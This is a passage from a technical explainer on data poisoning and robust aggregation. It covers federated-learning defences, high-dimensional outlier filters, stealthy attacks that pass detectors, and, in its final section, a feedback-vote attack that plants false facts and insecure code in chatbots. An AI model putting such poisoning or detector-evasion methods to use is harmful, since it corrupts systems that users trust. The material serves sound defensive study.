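Some robust methods can serve users with unusual data poorly even when there is no attack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, with each of 16 contributors using one image per round. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) reached only 75% accuracy, which is what a model gets by learning the two most common digits and ignoring the other eight. The trimmed mean and centred clipping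 didn't have this problem.

One remedy is bucketing, in which the server randomly divides contributors into small groups, averages each group's updates and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so with groups of two, attackers who make up 10% of contributors can contaminate up to 20% of the averages. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such steps can lower the breakdown point and also add computation.

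### Are large attacker's shares realistic?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controlled at least 20% of the devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this is far too high to be realistic for a large service. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The team, which included two Google researchers, put the practical limit at 0.1% of devices for attackers who can only change the data on a device, and at 0.01% for those who break into the device and alter its updates.

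The table shows what attacks of that size did to a plain average with no defence.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | Altered updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That seems fair for poisoned data, but generous for a ten-point loss caused by one device in 10,000. They make a stronger case for simple defences. With a robust rule in place, even attacks from 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Capping the length of each update protected the model about as well as more sophisticated rules, and limiting how much data each device could contribute was highly effective against poisoned data.

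Some sophisticated rules also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices holding dissimilar data, the plain average, the length cap and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

The argument depends on the cost of taking over real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues quote roughly $25 per device, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before any modification. But an attacker may not need real phones. *MPAF* (2022) studied attacks by fake clients that have access only to the shared model the server sends to everyone. With 10% fake clients, the attack cut the accuracy of a model that used the trimmed mean as a defence by 32% on the Purchase data.

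Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that an attacker could run fake phones on a laptop with ordinary emulator software. They also found that the updates in earlier attacks partly cancelled out across rounds. In one test, *MPAF*'s updates reversed direction on more than 35% of the parameters from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the model in one random direction throughout training and makes its updates smaller if the server seems to be filtering them out. It broke eight defences without any knowledge of the defence or of honest users' data, and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. They then built a detector for updates that kept pushing in the same direction, but changing a small random part of the direction each round evaded it.

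Shejwalkar and colleagues had ruled out fake accounts from the start, arguing that a service overrun by millions of them should fix its sign-up checks before adopting federated learning. The advice is reasonable but leaves the main question open. Both sides could be right about the systems they describe, because the attacker's share depends mostly on how hard it is to get an account. A chatbot that accepts ratings from anyone with an email address is a much easier target than a keyboard that verifies each phone. Account numbers can also understate the risk if the operator oversamples rare feedback, as in the earlier example of heart reactions.

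### Recent comparisons

More recent tests haven't produced a clear winner. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared nine rules on CIFAR-10 in *SpectralKrum*. They divided the data very unevenly among 100 clients, so that some saw only a few of the ten classes. Each round used ten clients, two of them attackers. Their own rule, SpectralKrum, finds the main directions in which past combined updates varied and runs Krum along those directions only.

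The table shows accuracy averaged over all training rounds for six of the rules. The last column gives the lowest score across six kinds of attack.

| Rule | No attack | Average of all settings | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 53.1% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 52.4% | 45.2% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several of Krum's best picks) | 51.7% | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 46.4% | 39.0% |
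| Bulyan | 39.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

The geometric median has the best average, but an attacker who knows the rule will choose the attack that works best against it, so the last column matters more for security. Multi-Krum does best of the six there. Krum does just as badly with no attack as with one, which suggests that its problem here is the uneven data. Bulyan needs at least 11 contributors when two are attackers, and it had only ten. Small gaps in the table probably mean little, since SpectralKrum scored higher under five of the six attacks than with no attack. Tripathi and colleagues didn't include a plain average or test attackers who adapted during training.

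*A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the best strategy varied with the dataset and with how the data were spread among users. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) outperformed the median, the trimmed mean and Krum by giving the server some trusted data on which to test each update, so the method can cope even when most contributors are malicious.

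Small groups further limit these rules. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on medical data from groups of four and six hospitals or regions. Krum can't tolerate a single attacker in a group of four, and Bulyan can't tolerate one even in a group of six. With four updates, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is the same as the median.

Operators often give more weight to hospitals with more patients, which can remove the protection entirely. In one group of six centres, one held 53.4% of the skin images, so a weighted median returned that centre's update whatever the other five sent. When that centre was the attacker, the attack itself lowered the accuracy of the rules that depended on weights by 16 to 25 percentage points.

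Rules that ignored size worked better against the same centre. Malkani retrained each model without the centre to separate the damage done by its attack from the loss of its honest data. The attack accounted for a loss of 2.3 to 3.8 points, and the missing data for 7.5 to 10.4. Even a robust rule that limits the harm from a bad update can't replace the honest data that the contributor would otherwise have supplied.

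## Why is it harder to find outliers in high-dimensional data?

In high-dimensional data, every honest point lies far from the mean, so a poisoned point can do a lot of damage without being farther away than the honest ones. A shift too small to notice in any one coordinate can also add up to a large one across thousands of coordinates. A defence therefore has to test whether many points deviate in the same direction, instead of judging each point by itself.

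The dimension, d, is the number of values in each update. For a gradient, d is the number of parameters in the model, which *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) puts at more than a billion for modern neural networks.

### Poisoned points of ordinary length

Suppose an honest update has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so its distance is about √d. If the coordinates are normally distributed and d = 10,000, more than 99% of honest updates are between 98 and 102 from the mean.

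If honest points have length about 100, an attacker can send points of that length along a single direction, and they will pass any test of length that honest points pass. If such points make up 1% of the data, they move the mean by 0.01 × 100, or one standard deviation. In one dimension, with a rejection threshold of 3 standard deviations, the same share of points could move the mean by only 0.03 standard deviations.

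Testing each coordinate separately doesn't solve the problem. It would catch a point whose length was all in one coordinate, because the z-score there would be 100. But the attacker can send a point that is 1 standard deviation above the mean in every coordinate. Its length is still √10,000 = 100, and no coordinate looks unusual. The mean moves by 0.01 in each of the 10,000 coordinates, which is again a distance of 1.

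In high dimensions, outliers can move the mean a long way even when nobody could identify any of them individually. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes this as the key conceptual difficulty.

### Why medians fall short

The coordinate-wise median limits the shift in each coordinate, but the small shifts still add up. For normal data and a small share ε, the one-dimensional shift of about 1.25ε standard deviations, repeated in all d coordinates, moves the whole estimate by

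$$\sqrt{d\,(1.25\,\varepsilon)^2} = 1.25\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

With d = 10,000 dimensions and a poisoned share ε of 1%, the coordinate-wise median's error is 1.25 standard deviations, slightly worse than the plain mean's under the same attack. The median's advantage is that moving the poisoned points farther away can't shift it much more. The geometric median is no better in high dimensions, because its error also grows as ε√d if all the poison lies in one direction.

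The statistician John Tukey proposed a median that avoids this growth. It is a point near the middle of the data in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes, and its error for normal data stays proportional to ε in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough in many dimensions. In a 1997 retrospective, Huber complained that the recently proposed robust methods seemed unable to handle even a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

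### A harmful shift raises the variance

The way out begins with the observation that poison can move the mean only by pulling in a consistent direction, and this widens the data along that direction. Suppose a share ε of poisoned points moves the mean by Δ. On average, these points must lie about Δ/ε away from the honest mean in the direction of the shift, so they add roughly

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

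or more to the variance there. In the example, Δ is 1 and ε is 0.01, so the poison adds about 100 to a variance that would otherwise be 1. The total variance over all 10,000 coordinates hardly changes, because each poisoned point is as long as an honest one. The increase is obvious only to someone who measures along the right direction.

An attacker could avoid leaving this trace by scattering the poisoned points in random directions. Their effects on the mean would then mostly cancel, so a defence can safely leave them in and only needs to catch outliers that shift the mean in a similar direction.

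The same formula limits the damage. If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, then Δ can be at most about √(ελ). With ε = 1% and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.03 standard deviations in any dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane prove a version that also allows for irregularities in the honest data.

### The filter algorithm

Two groups of computer scientists published the first efficient estimators of this kind in 2016. One of them introduced the filter algorithm, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, then adapted for real use. It works as follows:

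1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. Compare the variance in that direction with the most that clean data would show. If it is no higher, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, then go back to step 1.

The filter starts with the same calculation as the network detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked. That detector accepted the directions in which the data varied most as normal, whereas the filter treats unusually high variance in a direction as a sign of poison.

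The rule in step 4 depends on what the operator knows about the honest data. If the data are known to be roughly normal, the filter can look for a distance beyond which there are far more points than a normal curve allows, and remove the points beyond it. If the operator knows only a limit on the variance, the filter can draw a random number between zero and the highest score and remove every point that scores at least that much, so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score.

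The filter also removes some honest points. But when the variance is well above the clean level, most of the excess comes from poisoned points, so on average the filter removes at least as many poisoned points as honest ones. Only a share ε of the data is poisoned, which limits the honest losses to about the same share.

In the example, the poisoned points score about 9,800 and honest points score 2 on average. One pass with a random threshold removes all the poisoned points and about one honest point in 5,000. This holds whether the attacker put the whole length into one coordinate or spread it over all of them.

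Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on artificial, normally distributed data with 100 to 400 dimensions, in which 10% of the points were poisoned. The filter's error almost matched that of the mean of the clean points alone. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and a simple rule that discards distant points all grew with the dimension.

They also ran it on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. A well-known earlier study had plotted the two main directions of variation in these data and produced a rough map of Europe. Added noise ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. It also removed some of the real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so a method that looks for small groups far from the rest was likely to discard them.

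### What the filter needs

The operator has to know how much variance to expect from clean data, and learning this takes many points. With only as many points as dimensions, clean normal data with a true variance of 1 in every direction show a variance of about 4 in their widest direction. For roughly normal data, the filter's guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. For 10,000 dimensions and a poisoned share of 1%, that is 100 million points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

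The theoretical thresholds can also be too conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a filter that used them directly often removed no outliers, so they adjusted the threshold until the filter discarded 0.5 to 1.5 times the expected share of poisoned points. This requires a reasonable guess at that share.

Finding outliers also takes longer in high dimensions. The obvious way to find the widest direction takes time proportional to d², which is impractical for a billion parameters. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) showed that this kind of computational bottleneck can also be a security problem, by presenting an attack that made practical versions of strong defences lose their dimension-independent limit.

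Lee and colleagues designed a faster filter, RandEigen, whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data. It uses a randomised method to approximate the direction in which the data vary most, and it replaces the preset variance threshold with a check on whether further filtering still changes the result. It was about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000. It stopped all ten attacks they tried, including the one by Choudhary and colleagues, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

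The proof for RandEigen assumes that the attacker's share is below one twelfth, though the method still worked in tests at 20%. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might reach its goal without biasing any single training step much, so limiting the error at each step is not a complete defence.

### Sever: filtering gradients

A filter on the raw data can miss poisoned points that have ordinary features but harmful labels. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients instead. It trains the model on all the data and computes the gradient of the loss on each example. It then finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes the examples furthest out along it, and retrains.

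The state of the model at the end of training shows why this works. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, all the gradients add up to zero. Write g_honest and g_poison for the average gradients of the two groups:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{honest}} + \varepsilon\,g_{\text{poison}} = 0$$

If a model has stopped changing but the clean examples alone would still move it, the poisoned examples' gradients must be cancelling the clean ones. If an attacker controls 1% of the data, the average of the poisoned gradients must be 99 times as long as the average of the clean gradients. An individual clean gradient can also be much longer than the clean average, so poisoned gradients may not stand out by length, but they all point in the same direction.

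Sever is guaranteed to find a model at which the true average gradient is at most of the order of σ√ε, where σ bounds the standard deviation of honest gradients in any direction. If the loss is convex, this model is close to the best one. The guarantee is much weaker for a neural network, where a small gradient means only that the loss is nearly flat at that model.

The main tests used a spam dataset from the Enron emails, with 5,116 features, and a drug-discovery dataset, with 410 features. For the spam data, the table shows the error under the most damaging attack, and for the drug data, the error under an attack designed to fool the simpler filters.

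| Data | Share of poison | Error with clean data | Sever | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43–20.48% |
| Drug discovery (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

Most of the simpler filters did worse on the drug data than no filter at all, because they removed mostly good examples.

With 3% poison in the spam, six of the 48 attacks raised Sever's error to 13.53%. In these attacks, the model initially classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and they looked harmless. Once the filter had removed the other poison, the retrained model misclassified these emails and their scores jumped. Two rounds of filtering weren't enough to catch them, but three rounds kept the error to 7.4% or less.

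These are good results for a simple method, but the test helped every filter by using the true share of poison to set how many examples to remove. Sever also assumes that honest gradients don't vary too much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often vary very widely in a few directions, and poison that stays within those would be harder to notice. Tripathi and colleagues found a similar problem with SpectralKrum, which had no consistent advantage over simpler rules when poisoned updates varied in the same directions as honest ones. Sever also failed against the regression attacks in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which were designed to avoid detection.

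### How much error is unavoidable?

Even a perfect filter with unlimited data would leave some error, because an attacker can make two different honest distributions produce the same stream. The smallest achievable error depends on what the operator knows about honest data.

Take normal data with a known standard deviation of 1 and two possible means, a distance m apart. Under either mean, the attacker can add data exactly where the other bell curve is higher. The stream then follows the higher of the two curves everywhere, whichever mean is true. The attacker needs enough data to fill the gap between the curves, which sets the largest possible m:

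$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) - 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. When ε is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.0526 and m is 0.132. An estimator must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least half of m, or 0.066 standard deviations. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 5, that is an error of 0.33. When ε is small, this minimum error is about 1.25ε, which is also the largest error that an attacker can cause in the median in one dimension, so no other rule has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

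If the operator knows only that the variance is at most 1, the minimum is larger, because a few extreme values could be honest. Suppose 90% of the updates are 0, 5% are 4.48 and 5% are −4.48. The attacker may have sent all the high values or all the low ones. In the first case, the honest data have a mean of −0.236 and a variance of 1, and in the second, a mean of +0.236 and the same variance. The best answer is 0, and it is wrong by 0.236 either way. The general formula for this construction is

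$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}$$

which is close to √ε when ε is small. With a standard deviation of 5, the error at a 5% share is 1.18, about 3.6 times the minimum for normal data.

These minimum errors apply in any number of dimensions, since the attacker can use a single direction. The filter's error needn't grow with the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane show that it is within a constant factor of √ε when only the variance is bounded. For normal data with a known covariance, the error is of the order of ε√log(1/ε), which is 0.087 before constants when ε is 5%. They cite a more elaborate filter that removes the logarithmic factor when the attacker can only add data. For comparison, a 5% attack can shift the coordinate-wise median by 6.6 standard deviations in 10,000 dimensions.

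### What if most of the data are bad?

Once half or more of the data are bad, no method can guarantee a single good estimate. An attacker with half the data can build a copy of the honest distribution somewhere else, and the data would look the same whichever one was the original. If only 30% of the data are honest, the attacker can make two copies of that size and have 10% left over.

List-decodable estimation offers a weaker guarantee. The algorithm returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) applied this idea to estimating a mean. Intuitively, poison that resembles the honest data can't bias the answer much, and an algorithm can separate poison that differs from the honest data into another cluster.

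Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version of the filter that can keep more than one candidate subset of the data. If the data spread too widely in some direction, the algorithm may not be able to tell which end contains the honest points, so it keeps two overlapping subsets and continues with both. At least one retains nearly all the honest points and has a smaller share of poisoned points than before. A limit on the combined size of the subsets keeps their number manageable.

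If α is the honest share of the data, the final list has on the order of 1/α candidates. The best candidate's error can be on the order of √log(1/α) for normal data and 1/√α when only the variance is bounded. With 10% honest data, that is about 1.5 and 3.2 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors, so even the best candidate may be a rough estimate.

Someone still has to choose from the list. *Learning from Untrusted Data* also studies a "semi-verified" setting, in which the learner has a small amount of trusted data to help make that choice. For example, a list for a stolen phone might contain one typing profile for the owner and one for the thief. The untrusted data can't show which profile is the owner's, but a single session that began with the correct passcode might.

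### Filtering a stream in one pass

The filter as described goes over the same data repeatedly, but a system that learns from a stream may not have stored that data. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that reads each point once. Earlier methods whose error didn't grow with the number of dimensions, d, needed memory proportional to at least d², which is a trillion numbers for a million dimensions. The new method needs memory proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors, and its error is still within a constant factor of the best possible.

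The algorithm saves memory by storing the filters instead of the points. A simple filter consists of one direction and one threshold, and the system can apply it to each new point as it arrives. But ordinary filtering may take around d rounds, and storing one direction per round would bring memory use back to d². Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore built a filtering method that finishes in far fewer rounds. Each round uses new points because the algorithm can't go back to old ones.

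The drawback is that the method needs more data. When only the variance is bounded, it needs on the order of d²/ε points, compared with d/ε for a filter that keeps everything. With 10,000 dimensions and 5% of the data poisoned, that is 2 billion points instead of 200,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Using new points in each round is valid only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses one corrupted distribution and that every point is drawn independently from it. Concept drift breaks this assumption, so a threshold learned from last month's data may not suit this month's.

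Drift also increases the variance, as poison does. In the earlier example, honest updates moved from an average of 50 to an average of 70, or 4 standard deviations. If 10% of the stored data come from after the change, they add 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44 to a normal variance of 1. The filter would give the new points scores about 12 times as high as the old ones and remove them first. A shorter window would mix less old and new data, but the filter needs at least the 200,000 points just mentioned, and honest behaviour may change before they all arrive.

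### Following the same users over many rounds

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting better suited to change. The same n users or sensors report in every round, a fixed share ε of them are malicious, and the system must produce an estimate before it sees the next round. One example in the paper is a company that asks the same trial users, some of whom are fake accounts, to rate a series of new features.

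Filtering each round separately has the same weakness as the memoryless aggregation rules described earlier. If every round has an error of size δ, the total error over T rounds, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, is δ√T. Keeping each user's suspicion score from earlier rounds doesn't necessarily help, because malicious users can send reports that look ordinary in every round, so their scores never rise.

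Kane and colleagues instead join each user's reports into one long record and filter the records. Suppose 5% of users always report 1 standard deviation too high, and honest reports are independent from round to round. In a single round, these users raise the variance from 1 to only 1.05. Over 100 rounds, their errors add up, and the variance of the records along the direction that weights all rounds equally reaches 5.75.

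With this method, the total error grows only as the logarithm of T, so the average error per round falls as the history gets longer. Over 10,000 rounds, the natural logarithm of T is 9.2, while √T is 100. Kane and colleagues also found algorithms whose total error doesn't grow with T at all for some kinds of data, but these need a number of users that grows exponentially with the length of the record. Whether an efficient algorithm can do the same is an open question.

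The honest average may differ from round to round, so a change that affects all honest users alike does no harm. The other requirements are harder to meet. The participants have to stay the same, as with centred clipping, and there have to be many of them, because each round adds dimensions to every user's record. With 10 values per round and 1,000 rounds, a record has 10,000 dimensions, and the filter would need on the order of 200,000 users if 5% of them were malicious.

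The method also assumes that honest records don't vary too much in any direction, and lasting differences between people violate this. Suppose honest users differ in how high they tend to rate, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Over 100 rounds, these differences alone raise the variance along the combined direction from 1 to 5, close to the 5.75 that the attack produced. A longer history wouldn't separate the two, because both add variance in proportion to the number of rounds.

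## Which poisoned data do not look unusual at all?

Poisoned data look normal when they match honest data on everything the defence measures. The defence measures how rare an update is, but the damage depends on what the model learns from it. An attacker can therefore look for harmful updates that are common enough to pass, while the defence rejects some useful ones because they are rare.

### Rare and harmful are different properties

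Hampel's influence function has a counterpart for trained models. If a model has learned from n examples, adding one more example z changes its average loss on test data by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on the new example, g_test is the average gradient on the test data, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The example does harm if its gradient opposes the test gradient after adjusting for the curvature. The formula doesn't include how common the example is. Rejecting extreme examples helps because they often have large gradients, but many ordinary examples that push the model in the same direction can together do as much harm.

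Rejecting rare data also removes honest data. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users write in a dialect, and their updates average 4 standard deviations from everyone else's mean, with the same spread. A guard with a threshold of 3 rejects 84% of their updates. These users then account for about three-quarters of all rejected updates, and their share of the accepted data falls from 1% to 0.16%. The model will learn very little about the dialect, although nobody has attacked it. The first honest reports of a new kind of fraud would be rejected in the same way, even though they may be the most valuable data the system receives that week.

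### Poison that passes five detectors

In 2018 Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang asked whether an attacker could get past several common detectors with the same poison. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, they tested five on linear classifiers. Two were the sphere and slab rules described earlier, and the table describes the other three:

| Detector | Rejects examples that |
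|---|---|
| Loss | fit badly with a model trained on all the data |
| SVD (singular-value decomposition) | lie far outside the few directions that describe most of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each of the five defences learned what was normal from the clean and poisoned data together and then discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker could add three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones.

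Small groups of points can sway the three detectors in the table, so an attacker can evade them by concentrating the poison. Six identical examples are one another's nearest neighbours, at a distance of zero, however far they are from everything else. The model is also more likely to fit a tight group, which lowers the group's loss. Accidental errors rarely cluster like this, because they occur independently.

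Koh and colleagues proved that for two common linear classifiers, when the defence accepts any point inside a fixed, convex region, an attacker needs copies of only two examples, one from each class, to produce any model that poisoning could achieve. An operator could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

A few concentrated points can't move the centroids much, so to get past the sphere and slab defences, the attacker instead searches within the region they accept for the most damaging examples. Two of the three attacks first choose a bad model as the target, then look for examples that would pull training towards that model and that it would fit well. If this works, the loss detector flags little of the poison because it measures loss with a model that the poison has already changed, which is the masking effect in a classifier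 instead of a mean.

The table shows the error under whichever detector limited the damage most.

| Data | Error with clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogs and fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

For Enron, 3% is only about 124 emails. One of the attacks raised the error to 17% after 27 seconds of computation, while another took nearly five hours. The sphere detector was essential, because without it the attacker could have sent examples of any size. The slab and loss detectors each lowered the error by a few percentage points. Removing the SVD and nearest-neighbour detectors would have made no difference.

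These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test data and the learner's training method. Their poisoned emails were also only lists of word counts, which might have looked absurd to a human reader. The most relevant result for online learning comes from a variation in which the learner made a single pass through the data, taking small steps. The loss detector then reduced the damage significantly, because the attacker had planned for a slightly different model, but the attacks still worked against the other four detectors.

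### Giving up damage for stealth

An attacker can also choose how much damage to give up in exchange for a lower risk of detection. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Javier Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied this choice for regression models, which predict a number such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker picks the poisoned points that maximise

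$$\alpha\,L - (1-\alpha)\,R$$

where L is the model's error on honest data, R is the risk of detection, and α sets the balance between them. An attacker with α = 1 cares only about damage. R falls to zero if the poisoned points all lie exactly one standard deviation above a clean model's predictions, or all exactly one below. If honest errors are normally distributed, about 32% of honest points lie further out than that. A guard that rejected such poison for its distance would have to reject nearly a third of the honest data too.

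They tested linear regression on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data, with up to 45% poison. The operator chose one of three defences, and the attacker didn't know which. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. Huber regression limits the pull of large errors, much as Huber's estimator limits that of outlying values. The third defence was Sever, the gradient filter.

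When the attacker aimed only to do damage, some defences helped if less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, but did harm above that share. The earlier finding that most defences did worse than no defence comes from the tests with α = 0.1, where the attacker gave more weight to stealth than to damage. Huber regression performed poorly at every setting on all the datasets except energy use.

Removing genuine points raises the attacker's share of the remaining data, as happens when a threshold is too tight. In one artificial example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones.

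The size of this effect depends partly on how Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set up the test. Their trimming defences rejected 40% of the data whatever the true share of poison, so when there was little poison, most of the rejected data had to be clean. The stealthiest attacks also did less damage to an undefended model than the aggressive ones. I take the results as strong evidence against trimming a large fixed share of the data, and weaker evidence against filters in general.

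Knowing more about the attack doesn't entirely solve the problem, though. In another artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and still began to miss some once about 24% of the points were poisoned. By then the poison had probably pulled the model so far that clean points had errors as large as the poisoned ones.

Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation, and it accepts points near the mean. Poison that conflicts with the clean data raises the estimated noise, which widens the accepted band and makes BayesClean less likely to reject clean points. BayesClean beat most of the defences it was compared with once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, and roughly matched them when there was less poison and the attack was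 aggressive.

BayesClean has clear limits. The tests used a cut-off of half a predictive standard deviation, and a band that wide on each side of the mean holds only about 38% of normally distributed data. The defences as a group also did worse on neural networks than on linear models. The attack was not designed to evade BayesClean, and a band that widens when poison arrives could give an attacker who knows about it more room to add poison undetected, much as a moving standard deviation does.

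### Changes that leave the score exactly the same

The stealthy regression attacks only keep the risk of detection low. Some manipulations don't change the anomaly score at all, as Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, proved for a score based on the Mahalanobis distance. This distance extends the z-score to several measurements at once and allows for their correlations. For a vector r of deviations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

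$$d(r) = \sqrt{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}$$

In their setting, an engineer records how a machine responds to commands and uses the recordings to design a controller. The guard looks for the model of the machine that best predicts each reading from the one before, then adds up the squared Mahalanobis distances between the predictions and the readings. The attacker intercepts the readings and multiplies each one by a fixed matrix T that satisfies

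$$T^\top \Sigma^{-1} T = \Sigma^{-1}$$

After the change, every deviation r becomes Tr, but its squared distance, rᵀTᵀΣ⁻¹Tr, still equals rᵀΣ⁻¹r. The attacker has rotated or reflected the data in a way that preserves every distance. The score therefore stays the same for any data, including readings the attacker hasn't seen, as long as the guard assigns the altered machine the same plausibility as the real one.

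In the simplest case, an attacker reverses the sign of every reading. The data then describe a machine that responds to every command in the opposite direction. The readings are still consistent with one another, but a standard design method would use them to produce a controller that pushes whenever it should pull.

Tsuboi and colleagues simulated a suspension system with four measured quantities and judged each controller by its spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each time step. A controller designed from clean data had a spectral radius of 0.924, so disturbances died out. The attack raised it to 2.674, making the system highly unstable, while the anomaly score stayed at zero apart from rounding error. An older attack that changed the data by a similar amount raised the spectral radius to only 1.234 and the anomaly score to about 22,000.

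This attacker is stronger than one who can only add data, because they alter every reading and know the machine's true dynamics. The simulated engineer was also unusual in having no prior knowledge of how the machine should behave. An engineer who knew which way the machine should move in response to a command would notice the reversed signs immediately. Limiting the total change to the data would also help, if the engineer had clean readings for comparison. When the attacker was limited to about 40% of the full change, the spectral radius was 0.990 and the system remained stable.

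Any guard that reduces an update to a single number, such as its gradient norm, has some form of this weakness.

### Ordinary votes that plant false facts

Feedback on a chatbot's answer is usually a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so no single vote can be extreme. Hillel and colleagues showed how one user with no special access could exploit this. The user asks the chatbot to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up if it picks the false one and a thumbs-down otherwise.

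The choice is random because the model must make the false statement sometimes, or the user would have nothing to reward, but not always, or the reward would teach the model nothing. When asked to choose at random, GPT-5 produced the false version 43% of the time, and Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 47% of the time.

Each vote looks legitimate because the parts a defence can inspect are normal. The model wrote the answer itself, so a filter that looks for improbable text is unlikely to flag it. The vote is one of the two that the interface offers, and users are free to like any answer.

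Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model of the same size, and KTO, a training method that learns from individual positive and negative votes. The training set had 2,000 items, of which 200 were poisoned. The team then made the model choose between a healthy and a poisoned answer:

- For an invented African animal called a wag, the model chose the false claim 65% of the time, up from 5%.
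- For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the figure was 80.7%, up from 34%.
- For code that switches off a security check on web connections, it was 53%. When the model wrote code freely, 60% of its solutions contained the flaw.

Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so an operator watching that test would have seen nothing wrong.

The false facts were much harder to plant in free conversation. When the team simply asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer in every configuration with up to 5,000 training items, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code may have spread more easily because the model could already write it, so training only had to make it do so more often. The attack was also much weaker under DPO, a method that learns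 from pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for the forced choice and 5% for open answers. They call these results comparable to those under KTO, but the figures seem too low to support that.

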